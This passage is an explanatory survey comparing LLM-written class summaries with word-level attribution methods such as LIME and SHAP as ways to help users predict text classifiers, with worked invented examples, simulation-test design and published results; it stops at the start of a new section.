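# LLM-written class summaries and word-level attribution as explanations of classifiers for users

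## What is compared and how help to users is measured

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or legitimate. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label using millions of learned numbers. People cannot tell from looking at those numbers why an email was marked as spam or how the next one will be labelled, so researchers have developed ways to explain classifiers to their users. Word-level attribution, a long-established method, scores each word in a text by how far it pushed the classifier towards or away from a label. A newer method is the class summary, a short plain-language description of the kinds of input that the classifier gives a particular label. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can now write these summaries. The practical question for users is which method makes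 a classifier's behaviour easier to predict.

Word-level attribution is a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction, while a class summary is a form of global explanation, which covers the classifier's behaviour over many inputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) illustrates the contrast with a scientist who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation in general and a loan applicant who wants the reason for one rejection. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the example of a spam filter, for which a global explanation would give the words ("free", "winner") and patterns (strings of exclamation marks) that influence the spam label across all emails. Research on text has mostly studied local explanations. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues,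 2020) classed 46 of the 50 papers it reviewed as local, though it had set out to survey explanations that justify predictions, which skews the count towards local ones.

An invented classifier illustrates the difference. It computes the probability that a film review is positive and labels the review positive if that probability is above 0.5. It is usually right, but it labels short, mildly worded reviews positive even when they are negative. For example, it gives the review "A rather dull film." a probability of 0.70 and so labels it positive, which few people would do.

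### Scoring the words of one review

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known way to compute word scores without looking inside the classifier. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's input for each word is one if the word is present and zero if it was deleted, and the weight it learns for a word is that word's score. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, because the aim is to describe how the classifier behaves only near this review.

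Suppose that "a" and "film" never affect the invented classifier. Its outputs on the damaged versions then depend only on the other two words:

| Words left in the review | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| Neither "rather" nor "dull" | 0.60 |
| "rather" without "dull" | 0.70 |
| "dull" without "rather" | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Formally, LIME picks the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

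$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the review, $f$ is the classifier's probability for the label, and $g$ is a candidate from the family $G$ of linear models. Each $z$ is a damaged version of the review, and $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the linear model's squared errors, each weighted by $\pi_x(z)$, which shrinks as the distance $D$ between the damaged version and the original grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and his co-authors make it infinite when more than $K$ words have non-zero weights, so the reader gets a short list.

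A linear model has only one weight per word, so it can't show how a word's effect changes with context. In the table, "dull" lowers the review's score by 0.30 when it stands alone and has no effect when "rather" softens it, but LIME has to give it a single number. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. The scores can still reveal problems with a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

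Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different route to the single number. Their method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. The words are the players and the classifier's output is the winnings:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

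$F$ is the set of all words in the review, $S$ is any group of those words that leaves out word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the classifier's output when it is given only the words in $S$. Strictly, Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given those words; for text, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the usual practice of masking or removing the rest. If the words are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The score is therefore the average change in output when word $i$ is added, over all possible orders.

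The scores for the invented review can be calculated by hand. Adding "rather" before "dull" raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.70, a change of +0.10. Adding it after "dull" raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.70, a change of +0.40. The score for "rather" is the average, +0.25. For "dull", the two changes are −0.30 and 0, which average to −0.15. The other words score zero. Together the scores add up to +0.10, the difference between the starting value of 0.60 and the output of 0.70. SHAP scores always add up to this difference, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

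LIME gives no such guarantee. An unweighted linear fit to the invented outputs happens to yield the same two word scores, but the fitted probability for the full review is 0.625 instead of 0.70. LIME's weighting would pull the fit closer without forcing it to match. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting does recover the Shapley values. For a text of $M$ words it gives a version with $|z'|$ words left the weight

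$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

which becomes infinite for the full text and for the empty one and so pins the fit at both ends. This variant, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights. It works from a sample of word subsets, as any practical method must, since a review of thirty words has more than a billion of them.

A third family of methods uses the network's internals. The simplest version takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) refined this into integrated gradients, which averages each derivative along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input and multiplies it by that input's change from the baseline. These scores, too, sum to the change in output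 from the baseline.

However the scores are calculated, a user normally sees coloured words. In the invented review, "rather" would be green for its +0.25, "dull" a paler red for its −0.15, and "a" and "film" plain. The user learns from this that the softening word outweighed the complaint. The highlights do not show the effect of length, because shortness is a property of the whole review and no single word can carry a score for it. That effect is included in the 0.60 that the classifier gives before any word scores are added.

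### Describing each label

Class summaries for the same classifier could run as follows (again invented):

| Label | Class summary |
|---|---|
| Positive | Reviews that praise the acting, story or direction in strong words. Short reviews in mild language also get this label, even when they lean towards criticism. |
| Negative | Reviews that attack the film in strong words or go through its faults at length. A mild complaint leads to this label only when the review is long. |

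The summary makes the quirk easy to see, which also applies to reviews the user has not read yet. But it leaves out numbers, does not show how "rather" affected the classification of a particular review, and does not make clear what counts as mild language.

These summaries are accurate because the example stipulates it, but a real one could be fluent and wrong. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) describes natural language as an opportunity to convey patterns too complex to show by colouring words, but lists hallucinated, or baseless, explanations first among the new problems it brings. An LLM asked to describe the invented classifier might well say that positive reviews praise the film and negative reviews criticise it. Most people would find this plausible, and it would mislead them about every short complaint.

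Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two separate and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful gives the judge reason to rely on it when they should not. Highlighted words can mislead in the same way, since a highlighted "superb" looks right to a reader whether or not the classifier used it.

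### Asking people to predict

An explanation can convince people without informing them, so asking users whether they like it shows little about whether it helps them. The usual alternative is a simulation test, in which people predict the classifier's labels and the experimenter counts how often their predictions match, even when the classifier's label is wrong. In forward simulation, people see new inputs without the classifier's labels and predict the label for each. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the label the classifier gave it, and an altered version of the input, and predict the label for that version.

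Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed both tests, but in their counterfactual task participants would work out how to change an input so that the output changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had people predict the effect of ready-made edits, because predictions are easier to collect and score than edits people write themselves. Their version is now the common one.

Highlights and class summaries have different strengths in a counterfactual test. If one word is deleted from the invented review, leaving "A dull film", a reader with the highlights can subtract 0.25 from 0.70, get 0.45, and correctly predict negative, although the true probability is lower, at 0.30. A reader with the class summaries has to decide whether "dull" alone counts as mild, and could predict either label. If the original four words are kept and three more sentences of equally mild complaint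 are added, the summaries correctly point to negative, but the highlights don't help because they contain nothing about length. An experiment that uses only one-word edits would therefore be biased towards highlights.

The outcome measure is the simulation gain, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, write as

$$\text{gain}=\text{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

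They study LLMs that explain their own answers about tabular records, such as patient data. They use other LLMs in place of human readers, but the formula is the same for people. Hong and Roth (2026) use the same formula for question answering in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*.

Researchers disagree about how far a gain also proves faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring faithfulness from user performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who go by the nicer-looking highlights make better decisions but learn nothing true about the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg are criticizing studies of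 decision-making, but a milder form of the problem also affects simulation. Suppose a summary mentioned only shortness, while the classifier responded only to the absence of strong words. Short reviews contain fewer strong words, so the summary would help readers predict the classifier on ordinary reviews despite naming the wrong cause, and the mistake would show only on a long, bland review. A gain is therefore evidence of faithfulness on the kinds of input tested and weak evidence beyond them, though this qualification is unnecessary when the gain is used to measure help to users.

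### Four rules for a fair test

A raw accuracy score can be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Hase and Bansal built their study around four rules, each of which excludes one such reason. They found clear gains for few of the methods they tested.

Hase and Bansal keep the test items separate from the explained items. In the original proposal, participants saw an input with its explanation and then predicted the output for the same input. With word scores, they can do this without understanding the classifier. If the scores for "A rather dull film." add +0.10 to a starting value of 0.60, anyone who sees them can answer "positive". Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same items for both explanation and testing. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants see explanations for one set of reviews and predict the outputs for another. In the counterfactual test,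 they see an explanation for the original review and predict the output for an altered version of it.

The next rule is to include a control condition in which people see the same examples without explanations. Somebody who reads sixteen reviews alongside the classifier's labels may well notice its weakness on short, mild ones unaided, and without a control this learning would be attributed to the explanation. Hase and Bansal used each participant as their own control. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, returned to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. That seems a little too strong, because people have also seen the examples twice and practised the task by the second round. A separate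 group that saw unexplained examples both times would reveal these effects, but it would mean comparing different people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still uses the two-round design, with human users as well as LLM judges.

Hase and Bansal include equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who always gives the true label scores 50%. Without this balance, if a classifier is right on 18 of 20 film reviews, a participant who ignores it and labels every review correctly will score 90% at predicting its output, and even a perfect explanation can add only ten points. They also balance the counterfactual test by having half of the edits leave the classifier's label unchanged, so that participants can't do well by repeating the original label.

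Finally, participants must answer every item. Without this rule, very narrow explanations score too well. For example, an explanation might amount to "reviews containing 'masterpiece' get the label positive". If three of twenty test reviews contain the word and readers may skip the rest, they score three out of three. If they have to answer all twenty and guess on the other seventeen, they can expect 11.5 correct answers. Some researchers deliberately score only the answerable items. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen and colleagues ask annotators whether an explanation implies any answer to the altered question, set the item aside if it does not, and compute precision on the rest. This measures how often an explanation misleads when it applies, but not how much it helps a user over a whole day's reviews, which depends on how often it applies.

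The rules don't specify whether readers may look back at the explanations while they answer. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples in the forward test, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. This matters a lot for a comparison with class summaries, since two sentences per label are far easier to remember than sixteen reviews with words marked in red and green.

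### A gain worked out on twenty reviews

Suppose three readers each predict the invented classifier's labels for 20 test reviews, five of each type. The first reader has seen examples without explanations, the second has seen the same examples with highlights, and the third has seen the same examples plus the class summaries. The table gives invented scores for these readers and for someone who always answers with the review's true label.

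| Test reviews | True label every time | No explanation | Highlights | Class summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, labelled positive (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Unfavourable, labelled negative (5) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfavourable, labelled positive (5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Favourable, labelled negative (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct out of 20 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
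| Simulation gain | – | – | +5 points | +20 points |

Highlights gain 60 − 55 = 5 points and class summaries gain 75 − 55 = 20. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction, here 45 points. This gives 0.11 for highlights and 0.44 for class summaries.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the unfavourable reviews that the classifier labelled positive, where its quirk shows. On the reviews that the classifier got right, the reader with summaries did slightly worse than the reader without an explanation. A balanced test gives these losses no more weight than the gains on errors, but they might weigh more in everyday use. If the invented classifier were right nine times in ten and these readers kept the same hit rates, the reader without an explanation would predict 83% of its labels and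 the reader with class summaries 79%. A gain on balanced items measures how much a reader has learned about the classifier's peculiarities, especially its errors, and an explanation that produces such a gain can still make the reader's predictions worse in everyday use.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran such tests with LLM readers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They point out that balancing also means a score of 70% requires agreement with at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because the correct outputs can supply only 50 of the 70 points. They also found 20-item scores too coarse and too noisy, so they pooled five sets to get 100 predictions per score. The invented results have the same problem. Each review is worth five points, so the whole advantage of highlights comes from a single answer. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference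 between two such scores is about 15 points, so even the 20-point gain could easily be luck. Reducing that error to three points would take roughly 500 answers in each condition, or 25 readers with 20 reviews each, and more if readers tend to get the same reviews wrong.

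## How a language model writes a summary for each class

To write accurate summaries for the invented film classifier, an LLM would have to work out from the classifier's behaviour that short, mild complaints get the positive label. Since 2022 researchers have built systems that do this for text, tables, networks and time series. The systems differ in what they give the LLM to read, but most follow some version of the same procedure. For the film classifier it would go like this:

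1. Run the classifier on a pool of reviews, say 2,000, and record the label it gives each one.
2. Sort the reviews into two piles by those labels, whatever the reviewers really thought of the films.
3. Choose the evidence that goes into the prompt. It could be a random handful from each pile, a few typical reviews, or explanations of single predictions.
4. Ask the LLM what sets the reviews in one pile apart from those in the other.
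5. Apply the resulting text to reviews that played no part in writing it, and count how often it leads to the classifier's label.
6. Give the LLM the reviews on which the text failed and ask for a revision. Alternatively, generate many texts at the start and keep the one that scores best.

The comparison in step 4 matters because an LLM that receives only the positive pile can truthfully answer that these are film reviews in informal English, which is just as true of the negative pile. The sample in step 3 limits what the LLM can find. If short, mild complaints make up 5% of the positive pile, a random sample of five reviews has a 77% chance of containing none of them. A sample of fifty has an 8% chance of containing none, but the LLM may still treat two or three such reviews among fifty as noise.

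### Sorting by the classifier's labels

If the reviews were sorted into piles by their true labels, "A rather dull film." would land among the negative reviews with every other short complaint, and the prompt would not show that the classifier treats them differently. The LLM would then describe the reviews rather than the classifier. In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues explain classifiers of time series (measurements taken over time, such as heart traces). They use the classifier's labels both to choose examples and to score the finished text, because the explanation should teach the model's behaviour rather than a possibly different idea of the class.

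*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the text for a class described the classifier correctly but not the data. The system explains graph neural networks, classifiers that label each node of a network partly from the nodes linked to it. In one network, the nodes are users of Yandex Q, a question-and-answer site, and a link means that one user answered another's question. The classifier predicts which users stay active. Inactive users link mainly to active ones, but according to the class text, at least half of an inactive user's immediate neighbours are inactive. Armgaan and colleagues drew the neighbourhoods of some inactive users twice, once with the true labels and once with the classifier's, and found that the classifier had wrongly labelled the neighbours inactive too.

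Sorting by predicted label is necessary for catching such mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the prompt will include any. One of the classifiers that Martí-Pérez and colleagues explain is right 98% of the time, so sorting by predicted label and sorting by true label differ on only 2% of the inputs. A handful of examples from each pile will usually contain no errors.

### Scoring a text on new inputs

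Researchers usually call the score in step 5 fidelity. It is the share of held-out inputs on which someone who applies the text arrives at the classifier's label:

$$\text{fidelity}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h_s(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the text, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the held-out inputs, $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's label for an input, and $h_s(x_i)$ is the label that the text leads to. The bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The "someone" who applies the text can be a person, a program if the text amounts to a strict rule, or an LLM if the text is looser.

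Fidelity, unlike a simulation gain, includes whatever a reader could have predicted without the text. If a classifier labels 95% of its inputs harmful, the useless text "everything is harmful" has a fidelity of 95%. Scores from different studies are hard to compare for this reason and because a capable LLM reader can sometimes use prior knowledge of the subject to get the right label from a poor text.

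### Evidence from inputs and predictions alone

The simplest evidence to give the language model is a sample of inputs with the classifier's labels. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built a system that describes how any two groups of texts differ. If one group contains the reviews that a classifier labels positive and the other contains the rest, the system's output is a one-phrase summary of the positive class.

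Each prompt contains five texts from each group, followed by the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3, an early LLM, completes the sentence. Because each prompt holds so few texts, a smaller language model first learns to distinguish the groups, and two thirds of the prompts use only the texts it classifies most confidently. GPT-3 completes each of the 30 prompts twice, producing 60 candidate descriptions.

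A second model then checks the candidates. It receives one text from each group and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It answers again with the two texts swapped. The score for a description $s$ is

$$\mathrm{CA}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim D_1,\;x_0\sim D_0}\left[\frac{V(s,x_1,x_0)-V(s,x_0,x_1)+1}{2}\right]$$

where $D_1$ is the group that the description is about, $D_0$ is the other group, and $V$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The swap stops a model that answers "yes" to everything from inflating the score, since it gets exactly one half. Zhong and colleagues estimate the average from 400 random pairs and keep the best five descriptions. Ranking 60 candidates this way takes 60 × 400 × 2 = 48,000 answers from the checking model.

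They tested the system on 54 two-class datasets with existing human descriptions of the positive class, and counted a success when at least one of the system's five descriptions came close to a human one. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the datasets without the checking step and, by the counts in their results, on 31% with it. Training that version on 302 example descriptions raised the figure to 61%, and a trained version with 175 billion parameters reached 76%. The rise from 7% to 31% is good evidence that it helps to write many candidates and test them. None of these figures measures fidelity to a classifier, because the system described groups based on the datasets' own labels, and its descriptions were compared with human descriptions of those labels.

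Checking a description on pairs of texts also doesn't show whether a user can classify a single text with it. "Is more positive in tone" can put nearly every pair of reviews in the right order, but it gives no cut-off, so a reader may still be unsure about any single review. The preference for texts that are easy to place also means that the short complaints the film classifier labels positive would rarely get into the prompts that use this filter, because they look like negative reviews.

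*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) presents Summarize and Score (SASC), a method that starts from a number instead of two groups. SASC explains any function that takes in text and returns a number, using only the function's inputs and outputs, and scores how reliable each explanation is. On artificial functions with known explanations, it often recovered the right one. Singh and colleagues also used it on parts of BERT, a language model, and on the responses of single points in brain scans to language. A classifier's probability for one label is a function of the same kind, so SASC could in principle produce class summaries if run once per label. Probabilities carry more information than labels. For example, the film classifier gives "A rather dull film." a probability of 0.70, which makes it a less certain positive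 than a review at 0.99. But a summary drawn only from the highest-scoring texts would leave out these mild reviews.

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) specially trained a language model, *MaNtLE*, to explain classifiers of tables, where each input is a row of named features such as age and education. They generated about 200,000 artificial classification tasks, each with a known rule, and trained T5-Large, a fairly small language model, to produce the rule from examples. MaNtLE takes 10 to 12 rows with the classifier's labels and changes every label except the one being explained to "not" that label. It then writes one if-then sentence. For a set of liver patients' records, it wrote "If age lesser than or equal to 39, then patient is generally No".

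Such a sentence is about one label but covers only the rows that meet its condition. Menon and colleagues describe their aim as explaining subgroups of inputs, so a MaNtLE sentence is closer to one line of a class summary than to the whole summary. It can also leave out part of the rule. In one test, the true rule required two conditions at once, and MaNtLE's version included only the second. A quirk like the film classifier's also requires two conditions, because the review must be both short and mild.

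MaNtLE can write several sentences and keep the one that best matches the classifier on the rows in the prompt. The results show why a check needs new inputs. Menon and colleagues explained four classifiers on each of three datasets (income, reoffending and travel insurance), and compared MaNtLE with LIME and with Anchors, which finds if-then rules for single predictions. Averaging their twelve results for each method gives the following agreement with the classifier:

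| Method | Rows used for the explanation | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE, single most likely sentence | 56% | 53% |
| MaNtLE, best of one sentence per feature | 72% | 55% |
| LIME | 53% | 51% |
| Anchors | 65% | 60% |

Picking the best sentence added 17 points on the ten rows in the prompt but only two on new rows, so most of the apparent improvement came from fitting those ten rows. Menon and colleagues report that MaNtLE is 37% more faithful than LIME and 11% more faithful than Anchors, but those are relative gains in the first column. On new rows, Anchors did better than MaNtLE's best variant for eight of the twelve classifiers.

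The comparison also allowed each method at most 15 calls to the classifier, whereas LIME usually makes about 5,000 to explain one table row. In a further test on the income data, LIME had its usual number of calls, and MaNtLE wrote sentences from eight batches of ten rows, then chose among them using a larger set. The two methods performed about equally well. MaNtLE therefore outperforms LIME mainly when classifier calls are limited.

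### Evidence from representative examples

A random sample can contain several near-duplicates and nothing from whole regions of a class. GnnXemplar instead chooses examples using the classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs before assigning labels. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings. For each node, Armgaan and colleagues find the five nodes with the same predicted label whose embeddings are nearest. A node that appears on many other nodes' lists represents them well. The system picks such nodes, called exemplars, one at a time, always taking the one that represents the most nodes not yet covered, and stops when it has covered 95% of the nodes. The resulting set may not be the best possible, but it covers at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would cover.

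The LLM, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes a separate rule for each exemplar. It receives descriptions of the exemplar, of some nodes that the exemplar represents and of some that it does not. The system samples 50 nodes of each kind and sets aside 40% of them for checking. The LLM first writes a short program that separates the two kinds. If the program is less than 95% accurate on the checking nodes, the system shows the LLM the mistakes and prompts it for the single most important change, then prompts it again for the revised program. This repeats for up to five rounds. The LLM then puts the program into words, and the system joins the rules for all the exemplars of a class with "or" to form the class text.

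Fidelity on held-out nodes ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across eight networks. Three earlier methods scored between 0.22 and 0.56 when they produced a usable rule at all, though they were designed for small graphs such as molecules. Fidelity fell when Armgaan and colleagues picked the exemplars at random or asked for the rule in a single attempt. Prompts built from samples of 20 nodes of each kind worked better than prompts built from 100 or 200.

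On some networks, the rules rarely mislead a reader but often fail to apply. For a network of Wikipedia articles, the rules matched the classifier on 98% of the articles they placed in a class, but they found only 58% of the articles that belonged. One likely cause is that the nodes an exemplar does not represent can include others from its own class, which tends to make each rule narrow.

Armgaan and colleagues calculate fidelity scores for the programs, and translating the programs into words loses detail, so a person using the finished text to predict the classifier's labels would probably do worse than the scores suggest. In a citation network, for example, a paper belongs to the class "Rule Learning" if it uses certain terms or if enough of the papers around it belong to the class. The program for one exemplar sets the threshold at more than 80%, and another sets it at 70% for directly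 linked papers and 50% for those one step further away. The text gives only "a large majority". The programs also use the classifier's labels for each node's neighbours, so a person predicting one label would first need the labels of the nodes around it.

Martí-Pérez and colleagues use representative examples more simply. They pick three typical curves for each predicted class with k-medoids, a method that looks for the real examples closest to the rest of their group. GPT-5.1 receives line plots of these curves and a prompt with four steps: find the regions where the classes differ, list the most informative features, write rules with one main idea each, and check that the rules separate the curves. An earlier, shorter prompt had produced long, overlapping rules. The final check takes place within the same response and uses the same few curves, so it can't replace a held-out test.

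For that test, GPT-5.1 also served as the LLM reader. It predicted the classifier's labels for 100 held-out curves per run, either from the example curves alone or from the rules:

| Dataset | Number of classes | Example curves only | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 2 | 70% ± 8 | 97% ± 3 |
| UMD | 3 | 38% ± 6 | 92% ± 1 |
| ECG200 | 2 | 70% ± 19 | 67% ± 12 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 2 | 58% ± 2 | 57% ± 11 |

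The rules helped a lot on two datasets and not at all on the others. In Chinatown, the classes differ only at the start of the curve, which a rule can describe in one line. The ECG200 rules have to combine several regions and rely on words such as "often" and "sharp". Their meaning also changed from run to run. The average similarity between rules from different runs was about 0.5 for each ECG200 class, compared with 0.82 for one of the UMD classes, on a scale where identical texts score 1. SonyAIBORobotSurface1 has two equally common classes, so 57% is close to guessing.

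The same LLM wrote the rules and applied them, so the high scores may partly reflect its consistent interpretation of its own vague wording. However, 20 human readers also did better with the rules on the Chinatown dataset. Adding examples did not fix the weak results. With five curves per class instead of three, the score on SonyAIBORobotSurface1 fell from 57% to 47%.

Choosing typical examples is a poor way to find a classifier's unusual behaviour. The three most central positive reviews would almost certainly be ordinary praise, so the prompt would not include the short complaints. GnnXemplar's method could give such a group its own exemplar, but only if the group were large enough. A quirk that affects 5% of a class could fall entirely within the 5% that the method leaves uncovered.

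### Evidence from merged local explanations

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains many single predictions and then merges the results, so the class summary is built partly from word-level attributions. The classifiers in the experiments, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, are themselves language models that judge whether a text is harmful.

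The first stage, CLoVE, explains one judgement at a time. In one example, a judge wrongly labels the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A separate LLM gives reasons for each of the two possible labels and condenses them into short concepts. LIME then finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another LLM call discards any concept that these words do not support. The resulting explanation is that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

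The second stage, GloVE, merges these explanations into a list of rules. It groups similar concepts, and an LLM proposes several names for each group. FactReasoner, a tool that estimates how likely one statement is to follow from another, picks the name that follows from the most concepts in the group. GloVE repeats this until the list is short.

Gajcin and colleagues compared the rules with those of GELPE, which builds a decision tree from the words that local explanations mark as important. The table gives the fidelity of each.

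| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

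For Granite Guardian, GloVE's rules match or beat GELPE's word-based tree on every dataset. For LlamaGuard, the tree is ahead on five of the seven datasets, but some of its scores are uninformative. On BeaverTails, both methods have a fidelity of 0.73, but their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 0.70 for GloVE and 0.16 for GELPE. Most likely, the tree labels almost everything harmless and agrees with LlamaGuard whenever LlamaGuard does the same.

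The scores near 1 may also be misleading. In a separate run without the FactReasoner check, GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 0.99 to zero. With two labels, a score of zero means that the rules gave the opposite answer to the judge every time. This suggests that the judge labels nearly the whole dataset harmful and that the unchecked rules labelled all of it harmless. If so, rules that labelled everything harmful would score almost perfectly. On the more mixed datasets, the check usually helped less, although removing it for LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF cut fidelity from 0.77 to 0.32.

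Gajcin and colleagues also cite as a strength of GloVE that its rules cope well with reworded texts. In an explanation, this can be a fault. When they added unrelated material around the texts in OpenAIMod, the rules stayed accurate about harm but stopped describing the judge, Granite Guardian. Its accuracy fell by 29 points, while that of the rules rose by four. If the two were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the full dataset, they must now disagree on roughly a third of the texts.

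The rules also apply differently from how most people would read them. The rule "harmful if the text requests a weapon, despite a video game context" applies only when the text contains both the request and some conflicting concept, but a person would expect it to cover a request for a real weapon as well. In a study with 18 people, those given GloVE's rules predicted 60% of the judge's labels, and those given GELPE's predicted 58%.

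CLoVE's check against LIME removes concepts that the LLM made up, but it also removes true ones that no single word can support. For the film classifier, the first stage might well propose "very short review" as a reason for the positive label, and the check would have to remove it. The merged summary would then leave out the effect of review length, which the highlighted words can't show either.

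### The number of model calls

The five methods with published settings make very different demands:

| Method | Calls to the classifier | Calls to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | One per text in the two groups | 60 to write and 48,000 to check, for each pair of groups |
| MaNtLE | 10 to 12 per sentence | Up to 20 candidates per sentence, after 25 days of training on one graphics processor |
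| GnnXemplar | A label and an embedding for every training node | About a dozen per exemplar at most |
| Time-series rules | One per training curve | One per set of rules, plus 100 for a held-out check |
| CLoVE and GloVE | One per altered copy of every text explained | Several per text explained, plus those for merging |

Most of these methods need the classifier to label each input only once, and the LLM does the remaining work. CLoVE needs many more classifier calls because it uses LIME, which runs the classifier on altered copies of each text. At 5,000 copies per text, the number Menon and colleagues give for tables, explaining 1,000 texts would take five million calls. That may be feasible for a small classifier on one's own computer, but it would be expensive when the classifier is itself a large language model. Using far fewer copies is risky, since LIME was barely better than guessing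 on new rows when Menon and colleagues gave it about one altered copy per row.

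## What class summaries say and what they leave out

The summaries of the invented film classifier describe what the reviews attack or praise, how strongly they are worded and how long they are. Published texts about classifiers contain other kinds of information. The table lists eight kinds, the new inputs whose labels each one helps a reader predict, and whether highlighted words could convey the same information.

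| Content | New inputs it helps with | Could highlights convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical words | Texts that contain those words | Yes, over enough examples |
| Topics | Texts on the same subject in different words | Partly, since the reader has to guess the subject from the marked words |
| Tone and style | Texts written in the same manner on any subject | Only if particular words carry the tone |
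| Length and format | Texts of similar length or layout | Punctuation yes, length no |
| Conditional rules | Texts that meet the condition | The words involved, but not the condition |
| Exceptions | Texts that seem to fall under a rule but get another label | Only within one text, as words in opposing colours |
| Counterintuitive cues | Texts on which common sense gives the wrong answer | The direction of the cue, but not the reason for it |
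| Known errors | Texts whose correct label the reader can work out | No, because the scores don't depend on the correct label |

### Words, topics and tone

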